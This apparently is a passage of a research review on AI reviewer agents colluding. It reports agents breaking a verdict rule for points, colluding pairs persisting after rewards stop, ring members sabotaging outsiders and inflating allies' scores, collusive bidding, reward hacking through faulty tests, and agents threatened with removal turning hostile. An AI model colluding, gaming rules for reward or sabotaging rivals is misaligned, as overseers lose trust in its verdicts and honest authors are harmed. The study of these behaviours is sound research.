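The agents relaxed the rule in some way in 78% of the private notes they wrote after feedback marked a rejection as wrong. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing". After writing a note that relaxed the rule, agents accepted without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, compared with 9% after a note that left the rule intact. After an unsupported acceptance earned points, agents accepted again in the next episode 98% of the time.

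The transcripts from the original study show the same pattern. All 100 Claude Opus 4.6 agents and 98 of the 100 Qwen3.6-27B agents wrote a note relaxing the rule before they first accepted without the log. Claude Opus 4.6 agents that were still rejecting switched to accepting in 97.2% of cases after writing such a note, and never after any other kind of note.

The notes predict the switch well, but these figures don't prove that writing them causes it. An agent that has already decided to relax the rule will probably say so when asked to reflect, and might have switched without writing anything. When Cahyono deleted the notes after collusion had formed, most pairs kept colluding, though the notes may still help collusion to start.

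### What happened when the conditions changed

Cahyono let pairs play episodes with the reward until both agents had accepted each other's work in two episodes, then saved the complete record of their interaction. This produced 15 records for each of three models. Cahyono restarted the interaction from each record several times, changing one condition each time, so that every pair could be compared with itself. The experiments included 1,325 runs and 6,041 episodes, mostly on code-checking tasks.

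The table gives the share of episodes in which both agents accepted after the change, for the code-checking tasks.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, reward continues | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops without notice | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops and agents are told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
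| Penalty of 10 points with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, one agent replaced | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward stops, past chat deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, private notes deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, reasons for past verdicts deleted | 26% | 99% | 100% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Each figure covers 15 runs and between 59 and 75 episodes, except the one for GPT-6-Luna with one agent replaced, which covers 30 runs and 146 episodes. Another 15 pairs per model played ten episodes each without receiving a reward, and the two agents never both accepted in any of those 450 episodes. The agents therefore needed the reward to start colluding, but not to continue.

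**The penalty.** An agent lost 10 points every time it accepted without the log, whether the work was right or wrong. For a single agent, this is enough to make rejection pay. But it also creates a reason to trade approvals that the original game lacks. If 87% of the work is correct, the rules give each agent these average points per episode:

| | Partner accepts | Partner rejects |
|---|---|---|
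| Agent accepts, no penalty | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| Agent rejects, no penalty | 10.0 | 2.6 |
| Agent accepts, 10-point penalty | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Agent rejects, 10-point penalty | 10.0 | 2.6 |

Whatever its partner does, an agent scores 7.4 points more by accepting if there is no penalty, and 2.6 points more by rejecting if there is one. Even with the penalty, both agents earn more if both accept (7.4) than if both reject (2.6). This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. Repeated play can sustain cooperation here, as it can between reviewers in the formal models.

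The agents may instead have simply compared their scores with earlier ones. That would also have kept them accepting, because a typical episode of mutual acceptance now earned 10 points, while mutual rejection of correct work had earned none. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

The wording of the penalty affected GPT-6-Luna's behavior more than the size of the penalty did. The deduction was the same with and without the audit message, which told the agent that its acceptance had broken the verdict policy. With the message, collusion fell in all 15 GPT-6-Luna pairs. The other two models mostly continued to collude.

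**Replacing one agent.** When the reward had stopped, replacing one agent ended mutual acceptance because the new agent always rejected, though the remaining agent often still accepted. When the reward continued, collusion usually came back. Within five episodes, both agents had accepted each other's work twice in 15 of 30 GPT-6-Luna runs with one new agent, compared with 2 of 15 runs with two new agents. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always colluded within five episodes, whether one or both agents were new.

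Collusion came back faster largely because one agent in the pair was already accepting its partner's work. Gemini was the only model whose newcomers clearly accepted more often when paired with a colluder (49% of verdicts) than when paired with another new agent (22%). Collusion also re-formed in 69 of the 90 runs where the newcomer came from a different model family.

**Memory.** Wiping both agents' memory ended collusion in every pair, but deleting one part often wasn't enough. GPT-6-Luna's collusion depended on the past chat and, to a lesser extent, on the reasons recorded with earlier verdicts. DeepSeek kept colluding after any single deletion. With the chat deleted, Gemini pairs that had started with an open agreement still colluded in 22 of 23 episodes, compared with 11 of 50 for the other Gemini pairs, perhaps because the agents had restated the agreement elsewhere in their records.

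In a pilot with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono limited how many past episodes the agents could remember after the reward stopped. Agents that remembered only the last two episodes stopped colluding at once. Pairs that remembered five episodes colluded in 6 of the next 25 episodes and then in none of the following 25, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of memory. Pairs that kept their full record colluded in 18 of 25 episodes in both periods. For this model, collusion seems to continue because the agents remember when acceptance earned points.

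Cahyono tested another possible explanation, that the agents just repeat whatever fills their record. The test restarted pairs from before their first mutual acceptance, when their records consisted mostly of rejections, and changed the rule to allow verdicts based on a summary. Of the first 90 verdicts, 88 were acceptances, whereas agents that only repeated their records would have kept rejecting.

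These results probably overstate how persistent collusion is in general, because Cahyono used only pairs that had colluded within ten rewarded episodes. They also depend on the task. In a small repeat with database questions, five GPT-6-Luna pairs colluded in only 1 of 25 episodes after being told that the reward had stopped.

### Collusion, or a sensible reading of a bad rule?

The agents had no good way to follow their instructions, because they had to reject work that was mostly correct and could not abstain or mark it as unverified. A human reviewer in the same position might also decide that a clear summary was enough. Cahyono says the behaviour began as a reasonable adaptation to a rule the agents could not follow.

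*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026), a position paper about AI agents in markets, describes the related objection that agents may only be exploiting the structure of a stylised benchmark, which would reveal little about any general tendency to collude. The pair game is open to this criticism because its designers made the required verdict conflict with the profitable one in most episodes.

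Several results support the charitable reading. Rzeczpospolita reports that collusion by Gemini 3.7 Flash fell from 72% to zero when Shi, Zhang and Yang rewarded agents simply for accepting. If the agents had been colluding only to earn points, they should have colluded more. They seem to have broken the rule when doing so could be justified as making their verdicts more accurate.

Cahyono also tried to draw GPT-6-Luna colluders into other misconduct, using ten saved pairs:

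- An auditor asked each agent whether the full log had arrived, and an honest "no" would cost its partner 10 points. The agents answered honestly all 60 times.
- A partner admitted that its work might be wrong and asked for acceptance because it had accepted the agent's own work last time. When the work was in fact wrong, colluders accepted it in 2 of 27 cases, and agents with no memory in none of 27.
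- With the message channel closed, so that not even a summary arrived, colluders accepted in only 4 of 60 verdicts.

The most direct test of reciprocal approval in any of these experiments was asking agents to return a favour, and they almost always refused. They had become willing to accept a summary as evidence, but showed little loyalty to their partner. However, the test covered only one model, which had never bargained openly.

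Cahyono repaired the channel so that complete logs could get through, then planted faulty work. With this evidence, the colluders caught nearly all of it despite their earlier leniency. GPT-6-Luna and DeepSeek each accepted 0 of 45 faulty pieces, and Gemini accepted 2 of 45.

Other results make the agents' behaviour harder to excuse. Their instructions put the rule above the points, telling each agent to "maximize your total reward while complying with the current verdict policy". The agents also understood the rule, since they followed it in the first episode and no pair accepted each other's work in any of the 450 episodes without a reward. They began to read it more loosely only after they had lost points by following it. Rzeczpospolita describes the recorded reasoning of one Qwen3.8-27B agent, which acknowledged that the instructions called for rejection, decided that they were only a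 guideline and accepted the work to maximise its gain.

The agents also accepted answers too freely to have been judging the summaries carefully. In Luo and colleagues' ten runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the published percentages imply that the agents accepted 21 of 26 incorrect answers (81%) and 124 of 174 correct ones (71%). With so few incorrect answers, the difference could be due to chance, but there is no sign that reading summaries helped the agents tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

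The short channel was not the only cause. When Luo and colleagues ran the game with messages long enough to carry the log, the complete log arrived in only half of the cases, and the agents accepted about 95% of the work that came without it. Some logs counted as missing only because a strict check rejected copies with small formatting differences. Under a looser check, 63% of logs arrived, but the agents still accepted about 95% of the work that came without one. With the longer messages, an agent could have rejected the work and asked for the log next time.

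Agents given an impossible requirement sometimes report it instead of breaking the rules, if they have that option. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave coding agents problems with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code just to pass the test, but an agent could submit correct code that failed or report the fault. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, most models copied it, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. These tasks differ too much from the pair game for a direct comparison.

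Vaid's agents also broke the rule when working alone. When the instructions said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 single agents cheated. In teams with an empty record and no such statement, 4 of 68 agents did. Some apparent collusion in pairs may likewise be two agents responding separately to the same pressure.

The answer therefore differs between pairs. Two agents that agree in the chat to accept each other's work are colluding, even if each considers the rule foolish. Collusion doesn't require a bad motive or an instruction from the developer. Hammond and colleagues point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) that AI systems may collude simply because they learn that it is profitable. Agents that drift into acceptance separately aren't colluding, so the 93.6% figure is good evidence of how often unsupported acceptance spread to both agents in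 this game, but only an upper limit on how often they colluded.

The more worrying result for an operator is that many agents kept applying the loose reading after the reward stopped, when they had nothing left to gain from it.

### No test of whether strong work loses out

None of these experiments measures whether collusion leads reviewers to reject strong work. The pair game has no outsiders and no limit on places, and it treats answers as either correct or incorrect, so no correct answer is better than another. Neither agent gains points when the other's correct work is rejected.

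The agents also rejected some correct work, mostly because they followed the rule. In Luo and colleagues' constrained runs with Qwen3.6-27B, the agents rejected 50 of 174 correct answers, and the rule required all 50 rejections. When agents collude in this game, they approve more of the correct work, but also most of the incorrect work.

Cahyono's partner replacements provide limited evidence about retaliation. The remaining agent could have responded to a newcomer's constant rejections by rejecting the newcomer's work, but with all three models it still accepted more than half of it. The remaining agent had no rival to push aside and no ally to protect, so its leniency is poor evidence of how a ring would treat outsiders.

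## Experiments with rings of agents and the outsiders they review

Two simulated conferences include outsiders, which the pair game lacks. In a game by Li and colleagues, language-model reviewers compete with the authors they review and decide whether to cheat. In CABAL, by Zhou and colleagues, ring members follow instructions to cheat, first when they bid for papers and then when they write reviews.

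### A conference game with two rings of five

Fifty agents share one research area for ten rounds. Ten of them form two rings of five, and the other forty belong to no ring.

The prompt describes a repeated game with the same audits and suspensions as the numerical model. The reviewer picks a score from a short menu that always includes the honest one. Depending on the run, the reviewer may also be able to sabotage a rival's paper or give an ally's paper the top score. Ring members also read that they belong to an informal alliance of five researchers and see which papers their allies have submitted. When both dishonest moves are available, the goal in their prompt includes getting their allies' papers accepted.

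DeepSeek V4.1 Flash played 65 of the 90 conferences and Qwen3.7-Flash played 25, with five runs of each setting. The table shows how often reviewers sabotaged a rival's paper when they had the option.

| Model | Limit on submissions | Reviewers when no rings exist | Reviewers outside the rings | Ring members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Fixed | 12% | 12% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | Depends on past scores | 20% | 20% | 80% |
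| Qwen | Fixed | 14% | 13% | 30% |
| Qwen | Depends on past scores | 10% | 11% | 32% |

Reviewers outside the rings behaved almost exactly as they did without rings, so the extra sabotage came from the members. With DeepSeek, in each of the ten conferences that combined rings with sabotage, every ring member who had at least five chances to sabotage did so more often than any non-member who had at least five.

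Two small rings can therefore expose outsiders to much more sabotage. Ten of the 49 possible reviewers of an outsider's paper belong to a ring. If every reviewer has the option to sabotage, a panel of four DeepSeek reviewers under the fixed limit gives an average of 4 × (10/49 × 0.75 + 39/49 × 0.12) ≈ 1.0 sabotaged scores, compared with 0.5 without rings. For Qwen, the average rises only from about 0.55 to 0.66.

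### Sabotage without a shared goal

A member that counts its allies' acceptances as its own has a reason to sabotage outsiders, as the formal models showed. Li and colleagues removed that reason by telling ring members to count only their own papers. Under the fixed limit, DeepSeek members still took 39% of their opportunities to sabotage, compared with 12% for other reviewers. For Qwen, the rates were 26% and 15%.

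The gap between members and non-members shrank from 63 to 28 percentage points for DeepSeek, or 44% of its original size. Qwen's gap was much smaller to begin with, and about 71% of it remained. These shares are imprecise, ranging from 36% to 58% across the DeepSeek runs and from 49% to 90% across the Qwen runs. But the numerical agents showed no such gap when they had the same narrow goal, so the payoffs alone don't explain the remaining gap.

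The goal had even less effect on favouritism towards allies. With the shared goal, members gave allies' papers the top score in 94% to 98% of cases, averaged over the runs of each setting. With the narrow goal, members still did so about 95% of the time with both models, even though an ally's acceptance was then worth nothing to the reviewer and could take a place from one of its own papers. A member might still benefit if its allies returned the favour, but its prompt contained no record of whether they had ever done so.

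Li and colleagues interpret the remaining sabotage as in-group bias, meaning that agents treat their own group better than their incentives explain. But the models may have been following a hint. The experimenters created the rings, told members about their alliance and listed their allies' papers, so a model could reasonably infer that it should act like a loyal ally. Non-members mostly declined the same sabotage option, so its presence can't explain the difference between the two groups, though the word "alliance" might. Giving a group a neutral label, such as agents who joined the conference in the same year, would help separate the two explanations.

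The menu probably affected the overall level of sabotage. A model that would never think of marking down a rival may do so when the option appears in a list with a small stated risk. The rates therefore measure how often agents accept an offer to cheat, and could be much lower for agents that had to think of cheating themselves.

The reviewers received an honest score instead of reading the paper, so the game also leaves out a subtler bias, in which a reviewer reads an outsider's paper less charitably, finds more faults and sincerely believes the paper deserves a low score.

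Qwen fabricated results in more than half of the papers it wrote, while DeepSeek did so in fewer than 1%. But DeepSeek's ring members were far more likely to sabotage outsiders, so a model's honesty about its own work may be a poor predictor of how it treats other agents' work.

### Accepted value did not fall

The total quality of accepted papers mostly stayed the same or rose in the DeepSeek conferences despite this sabotage. The table compares each setting with honest review under the same submission limit.

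| Limit on submissions | Dishonest moves available | Author decisions that led to a submission | Change in accepted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | None | 87% | – |
| Fixed | Sabotage | 93% | +8.4% |
| Fixed | Collusion | 87% | 0.0% |
| Fixed | Both | 94% | +4.2% |
| Depends on past scores | None | 72% | – |
| Depends on past scores | Sabotage | 84% | +15.3% |
| Depends on past scores | Collusion | 70% | −3.2% |
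| Depends on past scores | Both | 87% | +17.5% |

The conference accepts a fixed share of submissions, so when authors submit more papers, it accepts more and their total value rises. A higher total under sabotage is therefore not evidence that sabotage improves the conference. The total value of accepted papers closely followed the share of decisions that led to a submission. Dividing total value by that share leaves changes of between −4% and +1%, all within the margins of error.

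The language-model game provides strong evidence that ring members mark outsiders down, but no clear evidence that the accepted papers got worse. This fits the formal models, where small rings mostly changed which papers near the cutoff were accepted.

### Whom agents choose as allies

In 20 of the DeepSeek conferences, agents chose their own allies. They could propose alliances in every round, and the recipients could accept or refuse. Agents accepted about 20% of proposals, and they proposed 58% of existing alliances again in the next round. In the later rounds, each agent had about two allies.

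The agents favored allies they had chosen less consistently than the partners Li and colleagues assigned them. On average, they gave a chosen ally's paper the top score in 77% to 86% of cases, depending on the rules, compared with at least 94% in the fixed rings. One possible reason is that chosen alliances could end after any round, while ring membership was permanent.

DeepSeek agents chose partners with roughly average records of past acceptances rather than the most successful authors. On a scale where 0.5 means choosing at random, their partners' records averaged 0.45 under the fixed limit and 0.56 when past scores set the limit. The numerical rule for choosing allies, which weighs expected acceptances against the risk of punishment, picked partners with weaker records (about 0.33). Alliances between authors of roughly average standing are more likely to let a weaker paper displace a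 stronger one than alliances between strong authors, many of whose papers would deserve acceptance anyway.

Agents may also prefer partners that share their willingness to break the rules. In *Studying Coordination and Collusion in Multi-Agent LLM Code Reviews*, a workshop study from 2025, agents that submitted bad code tended to prefer reviewers that also submitted bad code.

### In-group bias in language models

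Li and colleagues link the unexplained sabotage to two earlier studies. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) asked 77 models to complete sentences beginning "We are" or "They are". They collected 2,000 sentences from each model and used a separate program to classify each sentence as positive, neutral or negative.

Of the 56 models that could continue the bare phrase, 52 were more positive about "we" and 50 were more negative about "they". Across these models, the odds of a positive sentence were 93% higher for "we", and the odds of a negative one were 115% higher for "they". In web text written by people, the corresponding figures were 68% and 70%.

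Models probably learn much of this bias from their training text. When Hu and colleagues further trained several small models on posts by US political partisans, the two figures rose from 86% and 83% to 361% and 550%. Training one model on the same posts without the positive sentences about "us" and the negative ones about "them" left its bias at about its original level or lower.

The study offers only weak support for Li and colleagues' interpretation. Models trained to follow instructions, like those in the conference game, generally showed less bias than models without that training. The study also tested much older models than the game did, with GPT-4 among the newest. Writing a warm sentence about an unspecified "we" is also very different from deciding to lower a rival's score.

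The experiment in *Truth or Tribe* (Lei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is closer to review because an agent must decide whose answer to accept. The agent plays a character, such as a software engineer, and first answers a multiple-choice question alone. It then sees the answers of two peers, along with a one-sentence description of each peer. One peer is similar to the agent's character, such as a data scientist, and the other is different, such as an artist. The agent then gives its final answer.

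When both peers were wrong, agents were more likely to adopt the more similar peer's mistake. On MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of academic knowledge, Lei and colleagues measured how often agents that first answered correctly switched to each peer's wrong answer. When the peers differed most in their similarity to the agent, GPT-4o adopted the more similar peer's answer 21 percentage points more often than the other peer's. The difference was 20 points for DeepSeek-V3 and 36 for Qwen3-8B. When the peers were about equally similar to the agent, the difference was between 0 and 4 points.

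A correct answer from an outsider often did not help the agents much. The next table shows how often agents reached the right answer on MMLU-Pro when the peers differed most.

| Model | Both peers wrong | Only the dissimilar peer right | Only the similar peer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 52.8% | 58.0% | 87.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 61.5% | 60.2% | 86.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.1% | 49.8% | 86.1% |

A correct answer from the dissimilar peer helped DeepSeek-V3 no more than a wrong one did. GPT-4o gained 5 points when the dissimilar peer was right and 34 points when the similar peer was right. Hiding the peers' descriptions nearly eliminated the preference for the similar peer, which shows that the preference came from their identities.

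Part of the preference could be sensible. The peers gave answers without reasons, so their descriptions were the only clue to who was more reliable, and a data scientist may well know more than an artist about a technical question. A reviewer can examine the work itself, so it should rely less on such descriptions. But the bias was stronger in subjects where GPT-4o was less accurate, so it may matter most when a reviewer struggles to judge the work.

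Group identity seems to count for less when a reviewer assesses one submission at a time than when it chooses between an ally and an outsider. When GPT-4o saw only one peer, it adopted a similar peer's wrong answer 38% of the time and a dissimilar peer's 31% of the time. For Qwen3-8B, the rates were 76% and 73%. These figures cover all degrees of similarity, so they aren't directly comparable with the largest gaps above.

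### From collusive bids to inflated reviews

In Li and colleagues' game, chance determines whether a ring member gets an ally's paper, whereas the colluders in CABAL try to get assigned each other's papers. Zhou and colleagues formed rings of two or three author-reviewers who worked on similar topics. Each member had written at least one of the twenty papers that best matched each partner's expertise, so the partner's bid for it would look natural.

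Each reviewer bid on its twenty best-matching papers, with labels from "Very Low" to "Very High". The matching program scored every possible pairing by adding the topical similarity to twice the value of the bid, with "Neutral" counted as 0, "High" as 1 and "Very High" as 2. Raising a bid from "High" to "Very High" added 2 points, while no similarity score exceeded 0.74, so a colluder could outrank a better-qualified reviewer by bidding one step higher.

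The colluders bid "Very High" on all of their partners' target papers. Under honest instructions, the same reviewers did so for 16% to 18% of them. The share of target papers with at least one partner among their three reviewers rose from under 30% to between 72% and 77%. Some bids failed because other reviewers also wanted the papers, each reviewer could take at most five, and reviewers who still owed reviews to the conference had priority.

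The rings then wrote favourable reviews. Those told to give the highest defensible score above 6 gave their partners' papers about 7.4 on average, while those told to stay within what an honest expert could plausibly say gave between 6.3 and 6.5. Honest reviewers gave the captured papers about 4.9, so instructions to be discreet reduced the inflation but did not remove it.

Averaging removes much of the effect of a favourable review. If one of three reviewers adds 2 points, the paper's mean score rises by about 0.7. Zhou and colleagues measured a rise of 0.84 to 0.89 for papers that a partner reviewed. This rise may be larger because bidding can put two partners on the same paper and also changes which honest reviewers remain. The mean score of target papers that no partner reviewed rose by only 0.03 to 0.04.

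The effect on the whole conference was small because most reviews remained honest. When about a fifth of the author-reviewers colluded, the average score across all 300 reviews rose by 0.13 points. At about 2.2 extra points per inflated review, that corresponds to roughly 18 inflated reviews, or 6%. When half colluded, the average rose by 0.38 points, which corresponds to about 57 inflated reviews. The correlation between papers' average scores and the independent quality grades fell from 0.80 under honest review to 0.78 at both levels of collusion.

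The ranking did not get much worse when half of the author-reviewers colluded. One likely reason is that the favours partly cancelled out. If many authors get a similar boost, their papers gain on the honest authors' papers but not on each other's. The small rings also limited how many allies could review any one paper, and the colluders had no instructions to mark outsiders down.

Unlike the game by Li and colleagues, CABAL uses actual text, though its papers consist only of a title and an abstract. The modest effect on the ranking is evidence that small rings don't disrupt the whole conference. But the simulation stops after the reviews, without deciding which papers to accept, so it doesn't show how many outsiders would have lost their places.

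### Do reviewers mark down work because it is better?

No published experiment appears to show language-model reviewers marking down a rival because its work is stronger, which is the motive that formal models of envious referees assume. An experiment to test for this would need rival submissions of known quality, and would compare the scores a reviewer gives them with and without a competing submission of its own. An envious reviewer would give lower scores when it was competing, and the drop would be larger for stronger work.

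The sabotage in Li and colleagues' game is not enough to establish this, because the published rates combine strong and weak rivals and so don't show which papers the agents chose to mark down. A calculating reviewer would have little reason to target the very best papers, since a much stronger paper can survive one act of sabotage but one just above the cutoff might not.

Competition can make agents more hostile. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) told models in a group discussion that only one could win and that the loser would be removed from the platform. A judging model scored their messages for behaviour such as boasting and personal attacks. With four agents writing persuasive essays, the average score rose from 0.27 in an ordinary debate to 1.18 under the threat. The factual accuracy of their claims fell from 0.50 to 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1.

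In one version of that experiment, the agents judged each other and voted for the worst proposal. They could have used their votes to eliminate a strong rival, but Ma and colleagues report that peer judgment reduced the hostile behaviour. The hostility scores are based on what agents wrote, so they can't show whether agents voted against proposals they considered good.

Model reviewers can also recognise good work by their peers. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), twelve agents scored each other's answers, and the scores closely matched the agents' accuracy on TruthfulQA and GSM8K. On TruthfulQA, peer scores matched accuracy better than the agents' scores for themselves did. However, knowing who wrote an answer affected how agents scored it. The study used peer scoring to evaluate models, so its results apply more to reviewers in ordinary conditions than to rivals competing for a limited number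 of places.

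## Lenient or unfair review without any agreement between agents

Two agents that run on the same model may approve each other's faulty code because both overlook the same bug. An operator who sees only the approvals would see the same pattern that a collusion ring produces. Other causes can produce this pattern too, and each needs its own remedy.

### Preference for one's own output

Self-preference is a model's tendency to rate its own output above equally good output from others. Zheng and colleagues reported it in 2023, according to *Who Judges Matters* (2026). It is hard to measure because a strong model that ranks its own answers first may be right.

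*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) holds the answer fixed by comparing the rank a model gives its own answer to a medical question with the rank other models give the same answer. Every model ranked its own answers more favourably than the others did, even Qwen, whose answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments. Neither the order of the answers nor a judge's general generosity explained the effect.

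Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias, so most of it must come from the text itself. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether the cause is familiarity, measured by how predictable the text is to the judge. It reports self-preference as a ratio, and a value above 1 means that a judge favours its own output. Among the most predictable quarter of outputs, the ratio was still 1.48 on programming problems, though only 1.03 on health questions. Familiarity therefore can't be the whole explanation, at least for code.

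Each judge in the same study also had to guess which outputs it had written. On the programming problems, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs that the judge recognised as its own, and lower for those of its outputs that it didn't recognise. This doesn't prove that recognition causes the preference, because the same features of a text could produce both.

The evidence that models favour other models from their own family is weaker. *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) had large models judge the feedback that smaller models wrote on stories, and compared each small model's win rate under a judge from its own family with its win rate under the other judges. The Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 percentage points and the LLaMA judge by 2.6, while the Qwen judge was 2.8 points harsher on its own. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, found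 no strong sign that judges were more lenient towards their own family.

None of these experiments measured whether self-preference keeps strong work from winning. A small bonus can reverse only close contests, but averaging a panel's scores may not reduce it. When one ally among four reviewers inflates a score, averaging removes three quarters of the boost. If all four reviewers run the author's model and each adds half a point, the average rises by the full half point. An excellent paper by a different model would then need to be more than half a point better to win.

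### Reviewers that make the same mistakes

Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how much the mistakes of nine models from seven families differed. Each model read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence supported the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted a verdict as an error if it differed from the majority verdict of 100 human annotators.

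The number of independent judges that a panel is worth follows from how strongly their errors correlate. Suppose *k* judges have equal error rates, and the errors of any two have correlation φ. If *v* is the variance of one judge's errors, the variance of the panel's average error is

*v*[1 + (*k* − 1)φ]/*k*.

For *n* fully independent judges, it would be *v*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives

*n* = *k*/(1 + (*k* − 1)φ).

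The average correlation in Kohli's panel was 0.391, so its nine judges were equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. As *k* grows, *n* approaches 1/φ, which is about 2.6 here, so even a hundred judges with errors this similar would be equivalent to fewer than three independent ones.

The panel's majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items, while the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent votes, the majority was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, while fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. Even when all nine gave the same verdict, they were wrong about 9% of the time.

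Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagree, so some of these errors may be defensible readings that the models share. The result was similar on a task closer to review, in which the models chose the better of two answers and the nine judges were equivalent to 2.0 independent ones.

Models that make the same mistake can outvote one that has the correct answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When several models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so the majority outvoted a correct answer on about 14% of them.

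These models were answering questions, so we can only infer that the result applies to review. If a proof uses a valid but unfamiliar step, every reviewer on a panel might think it is wrong for the same reason. A fifth reviewer would then reject it too, without any hostility towards the author.

Automatic judges may also underrate the best work. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a cheaper, faster kind of automatic judge. The language models repeated nearly all of one such judge's confident errors and gave work lower levels than human raters did. One possible cause is that they avoid awarding the top levels, which would lower the ratings of excellent work most. But the data can't separate this from other causes, such as reading the scoring rules too literally.

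### When reviewers see each other's verdicts

Errors can also spread from one reviewer to the next when the later reviewer conforms to an earlier score. A direct test would show a reviewer the same submission with no earlier score, with a high one and with a low one, wiping its memory each time. Experiments in which judges discuss their verdicts come close to this, but they change more than the score a judge sees.

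In *SLMJury* (2026), small language models judged whether answers were correct. When they voted independently, the best three-model jury was right 89.61% of the time, only 0.06 percentage points better than the best single judge. When they debated instead, no group did better than its strongest member alone. The study attributes this to yes-or-no verdicts giving judges little to discuss, so a judge that had been right can switch to another's confident wrong verdict. This fits the earlier finding by Lei and colleagues that agents often gave up a correct answer for a similar peer's wrong one.

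One early misreading of a strong but unusual paper could lead to several low scores. This is an inference that the debates don't test, because their judges assessed answers that were simply right or wrong.

### Fabricated papers that pass review

A confident author can also sway a reviewer. The most relevant evidence is *BadScientist* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), in which GPT-5 wrote research papers about experiments that never took place. Three other models (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) scored the papers but could not run any code. GPT-5 had no information about the reviewers and received no feedback from them, so it had no opportunity to collude with them.

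Jiang and colleagues set two cutoffs using 200 real submissions to ICLR 2025. The strict cutoff roughly matched the conference's acceptance rate of 32%. At the lenient cutoff, the estimated chance that human reviewers had accepted a real paper was at least 50%.

| How the fabricated paper persuades | Accepted, strict cutoff | Accepted, lenient cutoff | At least one reviewer raised an integrity concern |
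|---|---|---|---|
| Claims extraordinary gains | 67.0% | 82.0% | 39.5% |
| Picks favourable comparisons | 32.0% | 49.0% | 35.2% |
| Adds elaborate statistics | 53.5% | 69.7% | 31.8% |
| Polishes the presentation | 44.0% | 59.0% | 30.6% |
| Hides a gap in a proof | 35.4% | 53.5% | 34.1% |
| Combines all five | 52.0% | 69.0% | 51.7% |

At the strict cutoff, every kind of fabricated paper did about as well as the average real submission or better. Papers that claimed extraordinary gains did best. The reviewers could have been deferring to a confident author, or they could have taken the better results in these papers at face value. To separate the two explanations, an experimenter would have to present the same results once in cautious and once in confident language.

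The reviewers often accepted papers after noticing a problem. When o3 raised an integrity concern, it still gave the paper an acceptance-level score in 26% to 52% of cases, depending on the strategy. The shares for o4-mini were between 50% and 100%, but that model flagged at most 8% of the papers, so its shares rest on very few cases, as do those for GPT-4.1. In these cases the reviewer examined the paper and found a fault but gave the fault too little weight in the score, which is different from rubber-stamping.

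Telling reviewers to look for fabrication did not make them stricter. Jiang and colleagues added the instruction in a test with 50 fabricated and 50 real papers. The share of papers for which reviewers raised at least one integrity concern rose from 57% to 86%, but acceptance at the strict cutoff also rose, from 28% to 44%. They don't report how many of the extra acceptances were of fabricated papers.

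A pipeline that rejected every flagged paper would lose many real ones. With the added instruction, o3 flagged 82% of the fabricated papers as suspicious, but also 45% of the real ones. When asked only to detect fabrication, not to write a review, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether the best real papers are flagged more often than ordinary ones. They might be, because papers on real breakthroughs also report extraordinary gains.

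### Correct criticism that changes nothing

Faulty work can get through even when the reviewer does its job well. In *Precise but Uncoupled*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of organising agents on 4,181 competition mathematics problems. One was a pipeline, in which a planner breaks the problem into parts, an executor writes an answer, and a reviewer approves it or sends it back. The other was a shared discussion, in which three agents work on one answer that all of them can see and must approve. Every agent ran on gpt-oss-120b.

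The pipeline's reviewer was more reliable, with 86% of its warnings pointing to a real error, compared with 64% in the shared discussion. But after a correct warning, the next answer changed only 33.6% of the time in the pipeline, compared with 93.5% in the discussion. The discussion also solved more problems.

Yang and colleagues attribute much of this difference to how criticism reaches the executor, the agent that writes the answer. In the pipeline, criticism arrives as separate advice, which the executor can acknowledge and ignore. In one case, the reviewer supplied a corrected answer and the pipeline still submitted the old one. In the discussion, criticism becomes part of the shared text, and the group has to approve the answer again. The experiment doesn't show whether the executor fails to take in the criticism or takes it in but gives more weight to its own reasoning.

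Two changes to the pipeline tested this explanation. The first required the executor to acknowledge the criticism. The second put the criticism into the material the executor worked from.

| Design | Problems solved | Correct criticism that changed the next answer | Wrong first answers for which the agents ignored criticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipeline | 85.2% | 33.6% | 48.8% |
| Pipeline, acknowledgement required | 82.5% | 17.5% | 79.2% |
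| Pipeline, criticism in working material | 86.3% | 22.7% | 69.8% |
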